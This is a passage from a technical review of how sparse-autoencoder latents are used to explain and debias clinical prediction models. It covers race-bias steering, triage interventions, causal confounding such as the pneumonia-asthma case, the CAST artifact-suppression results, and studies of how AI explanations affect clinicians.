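where $r$ is the latent and $\alpha$ sets the strength. They then gave the models 500 summaries of hospital stays and asked whether each patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. Steering raised the share of "Yes" answers by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger one. Steering with latents for white patients changed it by −1 and +9 points, even though the models then described most of the patients as white. None of the explanations that the models gave after steering mentioned race as a reason.

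This is good evidence that the latent can change the answer, but it doesn't isolate the effect of race. A latent that is also active on gunshot wounds and arrests may raise predicted belligerence through its link with violence, regardless of the race the model assigns to the patient. Ahsan and Wallace also chose $\alpha$ partly by how many "Yes" answers it produced on 100 other summaries, which favours a large effect. The comparison with latents for white patients helps, but those latents came from later layers, and they didn't test random latents. A direct check would be to write the patient's race into the same 500 summaries and ask the same question.

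### Steering to correct triage errors

If a latent represents a danger that a model overlooks, increasing its activation should help the model detect the danger. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested this on triage, the task of deciding which patients need urgent attention. The test used 400 short cases, and physicians had judged that 144 of them contained a hazard. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose language model, detected 65 of the hazards and missed 79. Yet a linear classifier trained on the model's internal states separated hazardous from harmless cases with an AUC of 0.982.

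Basu and colleagues trained an SAE on the middle layer and found 3,695 latents whose activity differed significantly between hazardous and harmless cases. They fixed each of the top 20 at its average activation in the hazards the model had detected, then at twice that value. Neither setting corrected any of the 79 misses or disturbed any of the 65 detections. Changing random latents had no effect either. Basu and colleagues suggest that later layers compensated for the change.

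Compensation is possible, but the SAE was weak. It had 16,384 latents and learned from 62,662 tokens, fewer than four tokens per latent, whereas Mu and Chen's SAEs had about 50,000 tokens per latent. An average of 1,455 latents were active at each token, so the 20 that Basu and colleagues fixed were a small part of any state. The chosen latents were also poorly suited to correcting the errors. The 79 missed cases were hazards too, so latents that distinguish hazards from harmless cases may already have been about as active in missed hazards as in detected ones. Fixing them at their average for detected hazards might then change very little.

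The hazard label is also uncertain, because some of the 3,695 latents may represent the style of an invented case. Physicians wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that only distinguished these two sources would reach an AUC of 0.83. The error count also depends on how answers are scored. Basu and colleagues searched the model's answers for set phrases such as "call your doctor", and a refined search raised the number of detected hazards from 65 to 105. About half of the errors that steering failed to correct were therefore correct answers in different words.

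Despite the null result, other edits to internal states can change this model's triage answers. At the highest strength, adding a single dense direction at a later layer, computed from the difference between detected and missed hazards, corrected 19 of the 79 misses and disrupted 4 of the 65 detections. The study also tested a second model, Steerling-8B, which routes its computation through 33,732 named concepts. Switching off the concepts related to hazards corrected 17 of 85 misses and disrupted 25 of 47 detections, while switching off random concepts corrected 26 and disrupted 29. Suppressing a hazard concept should make a model less likely to notice hazards, so the 17 corrections probably came from general disturbance.

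### Editing the note

Ablation and steering intervene inside the model and rely on the latent's label being correct. A researcher can instead start from the concept by changing one clinical fact in the note, leaving the rest unchanged, and recording both the latent's activation and the logit.

| Latent | Logit | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Moves as the label predicts | Moves as the score predicts | The result supports the label and the score, but the effect may still run through another latent |
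| Moves as the label predicts | Stays the same | The latent represents the concept, but this prediction does not depend on it |
| Stays the same | Moves | The prediction depends on the concept through some other route |
| Stays the same | Stays the same | The label is wrong, or the model ignores the concept in this note |

In the first case, a further step can measure how much of the effect runs through the latent. Let $x$ be the original note and $x'$ the edited one. The total effect of the edit is

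$$T = s(x') - s(x).$$

The researcher then runs the original note again, but gives latent $j$ the activations it had in the edited note:

$$M_j = s\big(x;\, z_j \leftarrow z_j(x')\big) - s(x).$$

The ratio $M_j/T$ estimates the share of the effect that passes through the latent. Suppose changing "independent" to "bedbound" in the COPD patient's note raises her logit from −2.44 to −1.54, so $T = 0.9$. If copying only the independent ambulation latent's activations from the edited note into the original raises the logit to −2.14, then $M_j = 0.3$ and the estimated share is a third. The two notes need matching token positions, and the share depends on the starting note when the logit is not linear. Restoring the latent's original activations in the edited note provides a useful second measurement.

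Ahsan and Wallace came close to this design with their pairs of notes that differ only in the stated race. They asked the model whether each patient was at risk of a given condition. The model should judge this from the patient's history, so the stated race should make no difference. For decisions about pain relief, they used Q-Pain, a set of clinical scenarios in which the patient should always receive medication. The versions of each scenario differ in the patient's name as well as the stated race. The race gap is the logit of "Yes" minus the logit of "No" for the Black version, minus the same difference for the white version.

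| Task | Model | Cases | Race gap | Change in the gap after ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cocaine abuse | Gemma-2-2B | 437 | +0.15 | none |
| Gestational hypertension | Gemma-2-2B | 229 | +0.18 | −0.03 |
| Pain relief | Gemma-2-2B | 100 | +0.17 | none |
| Uterine fibroids | Gemma-2-9B | 223 | +0.51 | −0.05 |
| Pain relief | Gemma-2-9B | 100 | −0.20 | none |

All five gaps were statistically significant, so the answers depended on the stated race. The largest gap multiplied the odds of a "Yes" by about 1.7. For pain relief, the smaller model's answers favoured Black patients, while the larger model's favoured white patients.

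Ahsan and Wallace then removed every latent whose label referred to race or ethnicity, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger. This changed the difference between the "Yes" and "No" logits by at most 2.9%. That figure understates the latents' role in the bias, because most of the logit difference should depend on the patient's condition. The change in the race gap is the better measure, and it shows that the latents accounted for about a tenth of the effect of stated race for fibroids, about a sixth for gestational hypertension, and none that Ahsan and Wallace could detect in the other three tasks. Removing race latents from five layers at once made little difference to the logits.

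The same approach had worked much better on a simpler task. When Gemma-2-2B had to invent a patient with a history of cocaine abuse, 88% of the patients it described were Black. Removing the single Black latent reduced this to 46%, while an instruction to avoid stereotypes reduced it only to 64%. On the realistic tasks, an instruction not to make assumptions based on race worked better than removing latents, and significantly reduced the gap in four out of five. Ahsan and Wallace suggest that race may be concentrated in a few latents when the model invents a patient, but spread out and mixed with clinical concepts when it reads a real history. The note edits show that race mattered in these tasks, but an auditor who relied on the race latents alone would have concluded that it hardly did.

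### Latents that fall silent before the answer

A general language model processes the whole case before it answers, so a concept can be active far from where the model selects its answer. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) studied this with 60 triage cases and three models (two from the Gemma 3 family and Qwen3-8B). The models answered each case once in free text and once by choosing a letter from A to D. For each model, the researchers picked three latents that were active on medical text but rarely on other text.

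In the layers Fraile Navarro and colleagues focused on, these medical latents peaked inside the patient's story in at least 98% of cases. At the last token before the model chose a letter, they were inactive in all 60 cases in every model, so they contributed nothing directly to the logits of the four letters. In the Gemma models, more than 91% of the total direct contribution from latents at that token came from those that peak on the answer options and instructions.

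The models may still have used the medical content, because later layers can move information from the patient's story to the answer token. In Qwen3-8B, a linear classifier given the model's latents at the answer token could not tell emergencies from other cases (AUC 0.53, compared with 0.999 for the patient's story). The model still chose an acceptable letter in 45 of the 60 cases, including some at every level of urgency, so information about urgency must have reached the answer in a later layer or in a form that the SAE missed.

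In models that generate an answer, a score calculated only at the answer token is zero for these medical latents. Mu and Chen's formula covers every token, so it can give a nonzero score to a latent that was active only in the patient's story. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not remove the medical latents, so it is still unknown how much the answers depended on them.

### One latent, different effects

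A single score beside a concept suggests that the latent does much the same thing in every note. Hoang and colleagues tested this by removing the same latent in up to 64 contexts and recording how the logits of all the words in the vocabulary changed. They scaled each set of changes to length 1, giving directions $v_1, \dots, v_n$, and averaged the similarity over all pairs:

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)}\sum_{i\neq k}\langle v_i, v_k\rangle .$$

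A value near 1 means that removing the latent pushes the output in the same direction every time. They applied this measure and tests for more complicated patterns to latents that a benchmark had linked to the country a city is in. Even for such a stable fact, a single consistent direction was rare, occurring for 14 of 1,167 latents with a TopK SAE, 6 of 1,750 with a Matryoshka SAE and 5 of 7,715 with an older type of SAE. For latents involved in copying or following rules given in the prompt, the effects were mostly scattered, as expected, since the correct word changes with each prompt.

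A mortality classifier has only one logit, so each direction is simply a plus or a minus. If a latent raises the logit in a share $q$ of a large number of notes and lowers it in the rest, the formula reduces to

$$C \approx (2q-1)^2 .$$

A latent that raises the logit in 90% of notes scores 0.64, and one that raises it in half scores 0. Much of the variety that Hoang and colleagues found cannot occur with a single output, but changes in sign and size can. The share of notes with each sign is easy to compute from stored scores.

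The effect can also change with the wording. Munigety tested the name latents in GPT-2 on unfamiliar words, new names and rephrased prompts. The latents' effects on the output weakened substantially, even where their activation patterns persisted. More selective latents also tended to have weaker effects (correlation −0.56). The ablations therefore need repeating at a second hospital, even if a latent is still active on the right passages there and its text examples are unusually clean.

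### Benchmarks with known effects

In real notes, nobody knows in advance which concepts a prediction depends on, so a concept ranking cannot be checked against a correct one. Benchmarks instead use cases in which the correct effect of an edit is known. In RAVEL, which Hoang and colleagues used to find their country latents, a model completes a sentence such as "The city of Paris is located in the country of". The researcher copies in a group of latents from a matching sentence about Tokyo. If the group represents the country, the answer should change from France to Japan. If the edit is specific, the model's answers about Paris's language and continent should stay the same.

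The search procedure selected 2,828 latents for the country attribute with the TopK SAE, 3,654 with the Matryoshka SAE and 12,900 with the older type, from dictionaries of about 65,000. These totals cover many cities, and any one sentence activates only some of the latents. Even so, removing a single "country" latent would miss most of what the model uses.

Researchers could also create a known answer for a clinical classifier by planting a dependence in it. They could add a harmless phrase, such as a fictional clinic name, to the training notes of most patients who died, then train the classifier on the altered notes. Deleting the phrase from a test note would then show its true effect on the logit. A good ranking should place the latents that respond to the phrase near the top, and removing those latents should reproduce most of the effect of deleting the phrase. The profession classifier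 that Marks and colleagues studied came close to this, because the researchers knew in advance that it might rely on gender. Passing this test would be a minimum requirement, because a planted phrase is easier to detect than frailty, which doctors describe in many ways.

### Why a failed intervention does not prove the concept unused

An edit may be too small to change the answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues removed the three latents in Gemma 3 4B most closely aligned with the difference between the two answer formats, and in a separate test steered against that difference. At most two of the 60 answers changed. The size of the removal averaged about 0.4% of the length of the state at each token. Few studies report this figure, and without it a reader cannot tell whether the latent is unused or the edit was too small to matter.

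Counting changed answers may also be too coarse, because a latent can shift the logits without changing any answer. Basu and colleagues found 0 corrections in 79 cases (95% confidence interval 0% to 4.6%), which rules out frequent corrections but not smaller shifts in the logits. Other latents, the residual or a backup route in later layers may also carry the same concept, as seems to have happened with race.

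*Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (Liu, 2026) gives the clearest demonstration that steering can fail on something a model uses. It studies medical exam questions that Llama-3.1-8B usually answers correctly but sometimes gets wrong after a long chain of reasoning. A linear classifier recognised these failures from the model's internal states with 71.6% accuracy, modestly above the 66.7% from always guessing the more common class. Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model away from such failures, on 1,273 questions, but accuracy did not improve. The same code successfully steered the model's refusals, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the failure to improve accuracy.

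Liu next erased the signal, removing every trace of it that a linear classifier could read. Accuracy fell by 3.6 percentage points, while erasing random directions raised it by 0.3 points on average. The model therefore used that part of its state, even though steering along it did not help at any strength. About 88% of the failure direction overlapped with a general direction separating right answers from wrong ones, so steering probably disturbed useful computation along with the failure. Because of this overlap, the erasure cannot show that the model used the specific signal Liu's label describes.

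A null result is much more informative when the researcher also tests an edit of the same size that is known to work, and gives a confidence interval for the change in the logit. Finding that removing a latent changes the logit by less than 0.02 is useful, but it covers only one route through the model. To show that the prediction ignores the concept, the researcher also needs to edit the note itself.

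### Why a successful intervention does not prove the concept was used

Steering shows what a latent can do at the activation the researcher chose, which may be far from any activation in a real note. Suppose the logit depends on one latent as

$$s = \max(0,\, z - 3),$$

and the latent's activation in a patient's note is 1. Steering it to 5 raises the logit by 2, but removing it changes nothing, because the logit responds only above 3. The latent had no influence on the patient's actual prediction. Wu and colleagues' clamping experiment is an extreme case, since an activation of 50 on an input without any text is unlike anything the coding model normally processes.

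Steering can also change a prediction through a latent that was inactive for that patient. Switching on a palliative care latent would probably raise the predicted risk of the woman with COPD, but her note never mentions palliative care, and the latent contributed nothing to her 8%. Steering therefore cannot justify including a concept in a patient's list. Ablating the latent from its natural activation tests its contribution more directly, because it removes only the activation that was present. Ablation still measures the effect of the whole latent, though, and a large effect may come from a part of its meaning that the label leaves out.

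Editing notes avoids the artificial state, but adding "African-American" to a summary shows only how the model responds to an explicit mention of the patient's race. Most of the discharge summaries that Ahsan and Wallace used to find their race latents contain no such mention. The model could infer race from other details in those notes or not use it at all, and the edits cannot show which. To find out what a particular prediction depended on, the researcher has to edit something already in the note, then check by exact removal that the labelled latent mediated the effect.

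## Separating what moves the model from what affects the patient

Suppose the independent ambulation latent passes every test for the woman with COPD, so its score of −0.5 is faithful. The score still doesn't estimate what would happen to her if she could no longer walk, or what a bedbound patient would gain from walking again.

A causal diagram shows why. Each arrow means that changing the first item could change the second:

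```
severity of illness ──────────────────┐
        │                             ▼
        └──> walking unaided ──?──> death within 30 days
                    │
                    └──> line in the note ──> latent ──> logit
```

Setting the latent to zero changes the logit but not the woman's chance of dying, because no arrow leads from the bottom row to death. There would be one if doctors acted on the prediction. Physiotherapy changes whether a patient walks, and any effect on survival runs along the arrow with the question mark, which could be strong, weak or absent. Severe illness keeps patients in bed and kills them, so patients who walk would die less often even if walking had no effect on survival. A model trained to predict death would still learn to lower the logit for them.

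Training fits the model to $P(\text{death} \mid \text{walking})$, the death rate among patients who walk. To choose a treatment, a clinician needs $P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{walking}))$, the death rate if someone enabled patients to walk, regardless of how ill they were. The association between walking and death can differ from the effect of walking on death in size and even in direction.

### The pneumonia case

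The best-known example comes from a large mid-1990s project that compared ways of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others at home. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes how one method produced the rule that a history of asthma lowers the risk of death.

The rule described the records correctly. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that fewer of them died than in the general population. Asthma affected survival in two ways:

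$$\text{asthma} \to \text{more severe pneumonia} \to \text{more deaths}, \qquad \text{asthma} \to \text{intensive care} \to \text{fewer deaths}.$$

The records contain only the combined result, in which the second effect was larger. A hospital that sent these patients home because their predicted risk was low would have taken away the treatment that lowered their risk.

The doctors attributed the pattern to intensive care, but that explanation may be incomplete. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, they thought that hospitals "probably" admitted patients with asthma immediately. In a later talk, Caruana (2017) added that people with asthma often seek care sooner. If so, some of them arrived at an earlier stage of the disease, and part of their lower risk would have remained even without intensive care. The danger of sending them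 home depends on how much of the lower risk came from intensive care and how much from arriving earlier.

On one of the project's datasets, neural networks reached an AUC of 0.86, compared with 0.77 for logistic regression. The researchers still chose logistic regression. Both kinds of model had learned that asthma lowers risk, but in the logistic regression anyone could find the asthma weight and change it. The researchers could have corrected the neural networks for asthma too, but they could not tell what similar patterns the networks had learned.

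Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained a more accurate, interpretable model on records of 14,199 pneumonia patients, 10.86% of whom had died. The model adds up separate contributions to the logit from each of 46 features and a few pairs of features. These contributions are exact, with no gradient estimate, residual or uncertain label. The model again predicted lower risk for patients with asthma, and also for those with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain. Caruana and colleagues suspect that these last two groups, too, received earlier or more aggressive care. Even a perfectly faithful explanation can therefore mislead on a question about treatment.

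An expert can repair such a model by setting the asthma contribution to zero or making it positive. Setting it to zero, as subtracting a latent does, gives patients with asthma the same predicted risk as otherwise similar patients. That risk is still too low if asthma makes untreated pneumonia more dangerous. Retraining without the asthma feature may not help either, because the model could partly substitute wheezing, another of the 46 features.

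### Treatments that mark severe illness

Drugs cause the opposite confusion, because a helpful treatment can raise the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues also built a model of readmission within 30 days, trained on 195,901 patients. It gave one patient a 93% risk, and the six largest contributions all came from drugs. They included etoposide and doxorubicin, which treat cancer, and ondansetron, which relieves the nausea that chemotherapy causes. Together they added 1.54 to the logit, which multiplies the odds of readmission by about 4.7. Stopping the ondansetron would worsen the patient's nausea without treating the cancer. Caruana and colleagues write that "the model is not causal" and leave it to experts to infer why a patient received each drug.

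Epidemiologists call this confounding by indication, because the reason for giving a treatment also affects the outcome. An invented example shows how large the distortion can be:

| Patients | Share of all patients | Share who receive the drug | Deaths without the drug | Deaths with the drug |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 20% | 90% | 30% | 20% |
| Less ill | 80% | 5% | 2% | 1% |

The drug saves lives in both groups. Yet 16.5% of the patients who receive it die, compared with 2.7% of those who do not, because most of those who receive it are severely ill. A model that had only this one fact about each patient would learn to add about 2.0 to the logit for the drug. The effect of the drug itself comes from giving it to everyone or to no one, while the mix of patients stays the same:

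$$P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{drug})) = 0.2 \times 20\% + 0.8 \times 1\% = 4.8\%,$$

$$P(\text{death} \mid do(\text{no drug})) = 0.2 \times 30\% + 0.8 \times 2\% = 7.6\%.$$

This calculation requires a good measure of severity and no other confounders. A model that reads a full note has some information about severity, so its score for the drug may be smaller or even negative. But training rewards accurate predictions whether or not the model separates the effect of the drug from the effect of the illness.

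Palliative care follows the same pattern, since advanced disease leads to both the referral and the death. The National Health Service trusts that run England's hospitals also differ considerably in how they record it. *SHMI palliative care coding contextual indicators* (2026) gives this as the reason that the SHMI, the health service's mortality indicator for trusts, does not adjust for palliative care.

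Such differences change what a missing record implies about a patient's risk. Suppose that 10% of the patients at each of two hospitals are terminally ill, and that 30% of these patients and 1% of the others die within 30 days. Hospital A records palliative care for 80% of its terminally ill patients and hospital B for 20%. Among patients with no palliative care record, 1.6% die at A and 3.4% at B. A model trained at A would underestimate the risk of patients without a record at B by about half, although the two hospitals' patients are equally ill overall.

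A change to the form's mobility field can change the prediction while the patient's health stays the same. If a new template fills in "ambulatory - independent" by default, the predicted risk for bedbound patients may fall. If the hospital removes the field, the predicted risk for patients who walk may rise. An ablation can correctly measure how much the logit depends on the latent in all of these cases.

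### Shortcuts in the documentation

A shortcut is a pattern that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that may not hold elsewhere. In clinical notes, it can come from a template, a section heading, a de-identification mark or a hospital's recording habits. *Clinical Note Bloat Reduction for Efficient LLM Use* (2026) argues that templates and automatically imported data create associations that fail at other institutions or in later years. Its remedy is to remove redundant text before the notes are given to a model. Whether training on the shortened notes improves performance at other hospitals remains to be tested.

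*Improving ARDS Diagnosis Through Context-Aware Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025), which concerns acute respiratory distress syndrome (a severe lung failure), found that even carefully chosen clinical variables can act as shortcuts if they stand in for the label. Removing everything that looks like formatting would leave these shortcuts in place.

Some phrases are hard to classify even when their effect on the model is clear. In *Interpretability-Guided Auditing for Clinical Language Models for Discharge Prediction*, Cho, Sutari and colleagues (2026) used 1,956 spine surgery stays to predict whether a patient would go home the day after the operation, which happened in 438 stays. They used only notes written before the discharge decision. Their model still relied on words such as "discharge" and "dc", because staff often write down their plans on the day of surgery.

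Cho and colleagues used SHAP to find the words with the most influence, masked those that were also on a list of discharge terms, and retrained the model. They left the test notes unchanged. The retrained model gave more cautious and better calibrated probabilities, but its AUC did not consistently improve and sometimes fell slightly. It also found fewer of the patients who went home the next day.

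Cho and colleagues consider the loss acceptable because masking removes invalid cues, but they acknowledge that some of the masked words may reflect legitimate planning. For example, "Likely home tomorrow if pain controlled" records a surgeon's judgement of the patient's recovery. Using that judgement may be acceptable in a model that helps staff plan beds, but a model meant to identify for the surgeon which patients are ready to leave would only be repeating the surgeon's own opinion. The masking was also incomplete, since in their example they masked "tomorrow" but left "likely home".

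### When an artifact carries real information

Doctors order tests and write notes in response to how ill a patient seems, so the existence of a record can be informative whatever it contains. A test ordered at three in the morning, for instance, may indicate that someone was worried about the patient. Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, examined 272 common laboratory tests among 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of the tests, whether the test was ordered was significantly associated with survival over three years. For 118 of the 174 tests that allowed the comparison, the timing of the order predicted survival better than the result did.

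Sicker patients also have more data in their records. *Hidden in plain sight* (Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues, 2014) compared anaesthesia patients by the American Society of Anesthesiologists' classes of physical health. Patients in class 4, who have life-threatening disease, had 5.05 times as many days with laboratory results as the healthy patients in class 1, and 6.85 times as many days with medication orders. In the pneumonia model, a missing blood urea nitrogen result lowered the predicted risk, probably because doctors tend not to order this test for patients who look healthy.

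Some researchers use this information deliberately. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors* describes CONCERN, a warning system that looks for signs of nurses' concern in how they document a patient's care, including the comments they add to charts.

"Artifact" and "clinical" are therefore not exclusive categories. One describes the form of a piece of text, while the other often describes why it predicts the outcome. The table gives possible explanations for four patterns:

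| Pattern | How it could reflect the patient's health | What would break the link |
|---|---|---|
| An empty mobility field | The patient was too ill for an assessment | A form with a default answer |
| A ticked box for "services considered" | Staff expected the patient to need support | A rule that staff tick it for everyone |
| No blood urea nitrogen result | The patient looked healthy | A standard set of tests at every admission |
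| Many placeholders for doctors' names | A complicated stay involved many specialists | New de-identification software |

The second row resembles a latent that CAST suppresses. Its label describes tick marks beside "yes" and "no", and its example is a question about whether staff had considered services, with "yes" ticked. CAST keeps the mobility latents, whose examples are also completed form fields. Both kinds of field contain an answer about the patient, but the labelling model classed one as formatting and the other as clinical. Subtracting the tick-mark latent may remove part of the answer along with the tick mark. Mu and Chen acknowledge that artifact latents may carry valid clinical information and recommend that experts review the suppressed set.

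### The CAST suppression experiment

Mu and Chen tested whether a classifier predicts death better without the artifact latents. They compared CAST with ordinary fine-tuning of the same layers and with a simpler method, which deletes the visible artifacts from the text before fine-tuning. The AUCs on the MIMIC-IV test notes were:

| Encoder and layer | Ordinary fine-tuning | Text deletion | CAST with TopK | CAST with Matryoshka |
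|---|---|---|---|---|
| ClinicalBERT, layer 11 | 0.832 | 0.855 | 0.858 | 0.838 |
| ClinicalBERT, layer 8 | 0.825 | 0.823 | 0.843 | 0.842 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 11 | 0.867 | 0.857 | 0.874 | 0.864 |
| Clinical-Longformer, layer 8 | 0.856 | 0.837 | 0.852 | 0.853 |

The first row has the largest gain, from 0.832 to 0.858, but deleting text achieved nearly all of it without an SAE. In the other three rows, deleting text scored below ordinary fine-tuning and 0.015 to 0.020 below CAST with TopK. Suppressing latents therefore seems more dependable than deleting text, although at layer 8 of Clinical-Longformer neither method matched ordinary fine-tuning.

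Mu and Chen resampled the test notes to see which differences could be due to chance. CAST raised the AUC significantly in four of its eight comparisons with ordinary fine-tuning and lowered it about as clearly in one, Matryoshka at layer 11 of Clinical-Longformer. None of the eight showed a significant gain in the area under the precision-recall curve (PR-AUC), which gives more weight to the rare deaths.

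Resampling the notes does not measure how much the results would change if the classifiers were retrained, and every run used the same random seed. The ClinicalBERT baseline ranged from 0.825 to 0.842 depending on which layers Mu and Chen trained, so a gain of 0.026 over one baseline is less impressive than it looks. The baseline of 0.832 may also have been a poor run, which would explain why two different methods improved on it by similar amounts.

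CAST's effect on calibration was more consistent. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 for death, 0 for survival), so lower is better. CAST improved it in seven of the eight comparisons, and the best CAST model reached 0.051. However, predicting the overall death rate of 3.6% for every patient would give a better score, about 0.035. All of these models overstate the risk, probably because training gives extra weight to deaths, and CAST only partly corrects the overstatement.

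Removing a useful shortcut should lower AUC on test notes from the same hospital. If line breaks helped to predict death in Beth Israel's training notes, they should also help in its test notes. A rise in AUC suggests that the suppressed latents mostly added noise, or that the classifier had learned coincidences from the small number of deaths in its training data. Removing such latents is worthwhile, but it is different from removing a shortcut that works at one hospital and fails at another.

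Some of the suppressed latents probably contributed little to the gain. Three of the latents that Mu and Chen published as examples respond to the bracketed placeholders in MIMIC-III, which do not appear in the MIMIC-IV notes used to train the classifiers. Unless those latents also respond to other text, subtracting them has almost no effect when the model processes these notes.

Mu and Chen then applied the trained classifiers to 42,548 MIMIC-III notes. With TopK, CAST raised ClinicalBERT's AUC from 0.826 to 0.842 at layer 11 and from 0.803 to 0.828 at layer 8. It raised Clinical-Longformer's AUC from 0.848 to 0.853 at layer 11 but lowered it from 0.850 to 0.843 at layer 8. These older notes use different templates, so the results are some evidence that the gains do not depend on one note format. But the notes come from the same hospital, and Mu and Chen do not present the experiment as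 a test of performance under changed conditions.

The two collections also overlap, since both contain the same admissions from 2008 to 2012, under patient numbers that researchers cannot match (Johnson, Pollard and Mark, 2022, *MIMIC-III Clinical Database CareVue subset*). Mu and Chen do not mention removing these admissions, so some of the MIMIC-III test notes may describe stays from the training set. Any advantage from this overlap would apply to ordinary fine-tuning as well as CAST, so it mainly casts doubt on the absolute figures. The CareVue subset leaves out patients who appear in MIMIC-IV and would allow a cleaner test, but it contains a disproportionate number of deaths because patients who survived were more likely to return and appear in the later collection.

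### Blocking equal numbers of latents

CAST might help because it removes something from the states, whatever the latents represent. To test this, Mu and Chen blocked equal numbers of artifact latents and mortality-related latents in ClinicalBERT at layer 11. Blocking the artifact latents improved F1 and PR-AUC compared with ordinary fine-tuning, while blocking the mortality-related latents made both worse.

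The opposite results are good evidence that the labels separate more useful latents from less useful ones. However, blocking the same number of latents in each group may not change the model's states by the same amount. If the mortality-related latents are active more often or more strongly, blocking them removes more of each state and could do more damage for that reason alone. Comparing the results with those from random groups of latents, matched for the size of the edit, would help to rule this out.

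The drop in performance also does not show that the mortality-related latents represent causes of death. Blocking a latent for palliative care, a cancer drug or the mobility field would also remove information that helps predict death. In the pneumonia model, removing the asthma term would probably have made predictions slightly worse on the original records, although using that term to decide whom to admit would have been dangerous.

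### How to tell a shortcut from a sound signal

Data from a single hospital may not be enough to distinguish a shortcut from a sound signal. In *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a translation model whose training data contains only male doctors. A neuron that is active for these doctors could represent "doctor" or "male", and only text about female doctors or about men who are not doctors can show which. The standard mobility line raises the same problem.

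Notes from other hospitals can separate them. An auditor could train two classifiers at one hospital, one with the latent and one without it, and compare them there and at a second hospital:

| What the latent contributes | Effect of leaving it out at the first hospital | Effect at the second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| A local shortcut | AUC falls | AUC stays the same or rises |
| A sound signal | AUC falls | AUC falls |
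| Noise | AUC stays the same or rises | AUC stays the same or rises |

The comparison needs both classifiers because accuracy may fall at the second hospital for other reasons. *Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (2025) attributes such losses to differences in both patients and documentation. The latent may also respond differently to unfamiliar text. Lee and colleagues cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat-formatted text but that did not transfer to ordinary web text. The auditor should therefore check that the latent still responds to the same kind of passage before interpreting a change in AUC.

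Changing the template tests the effect of documentation more directly, because the patient stays the same. A researcher can rename headings, reorder sections or reword the mobility line, then measure how much the logit changes. A large change suggests that the model depends on the note's form. When a hospital redesigns its notes, comparing predictions from just before and just after the redesign would show its effect on real documents.

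Subgroup checks look for patterns that hold on average but fail for some patients. If staff fill in the mobility field less often for patients who need an interpreter, the model would lack a sign of recovery for those patients and might overestimate their risk. Comparing predicted with actual deaths in each group, with and without suppression, could reveal this. The CAST test set has only about 270 deaths, so a group with a tenth of the patients would have about 27. The check has to compare outcomes because removing latents labelled with a group's name may barely change the model's dependence on group membership, as happened with race.

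Expert reviewers can add knowledge that the notes do not contain. A ward nurse may know that the mobility field has a default answer, and a palliative care doctor may know which patients are referred. Reviewers should read the passages behind both the suppressed latents and the remaining influential ones, because a latent with a clinical name can still depend on a template.

The asthma pattern could have passed the first three tests, because other hospitals probably treated such patients intensively too, no template created the association, and it could have held for men and women of every age. Doctors questioned the pattern because they knew that asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous. To estimate the risk of treating these patients at home, researchers would need data on similar patients who received less care. Caruana and colleagues note that changing or randomising care to collect such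 data is usually unethical.

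## Reporting a concept ranking to clinicians and auditors

Doctors recognised the asthma pattern as dangerous while researchers were still choosing a model, before it could affect any patient's care. A clinician who sees a ranked list of concepts beside a patient's predicted risk has less time and an immediate decision to make. Several experiments have tested how clinicians respond in that situation, but they used other kinds of explanation.

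### How explanations change clinicians' decisions

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, tested 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The clinicians read about patients with acute respiratory failure and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and COPD were as causes. They assessed two cases without help and six with a model's predictions, three of which were systematically biased. About half of the clinicians, chosen at random, also saw image-based explanations. Their unaided accuracy was 73.0%, and the predictions changed it by these amounts, in percentage points:

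| Predictions | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Systematically biased | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The explanations reduced the harm from biased predictions by an estimated 2.3 points (95% confidence interval −2.7 to +7.2). They may have helped, but even a 7.2-point reduction would leave a loss of about four points.

According to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, the explanations shown to clinicians explicitly indicated that the biased models were using irrelevant information, such as low bone density in patients over 80. A concept list would put "low bone density" into words, which may be easier to notice than a marked region of an X-ray, but the study did not test that.

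The systematic review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw a model's predictions. Adding a map of the influential pixels brought it to 88.5%, which was not a significant further gain. The review rated only eight of its studies (15.7%) as having a low risk of bias.

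Written explanations have done better. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 cases alone or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output. Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those without help, and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw little more than a diagnosis. Some of that advantage may come from better advice, since GPT-4 was right in 80% of cases when it wrote out its reasoning and in 75% when it did not.

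Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists find and correct errors, but their figures for wrong diagnoses give this weaker support. Radiologists repeated 30.4% of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when it gave step-by-step reasoning, about the same as when it gave only a diagnosis (25.0% to 30.6%). When it gave a ranked list of five possible diagnoses, they repeated its wrong first choice in 63.3% to 80.0% of cases. The comparison is rough because GPT-4 made different mistakes in each format.

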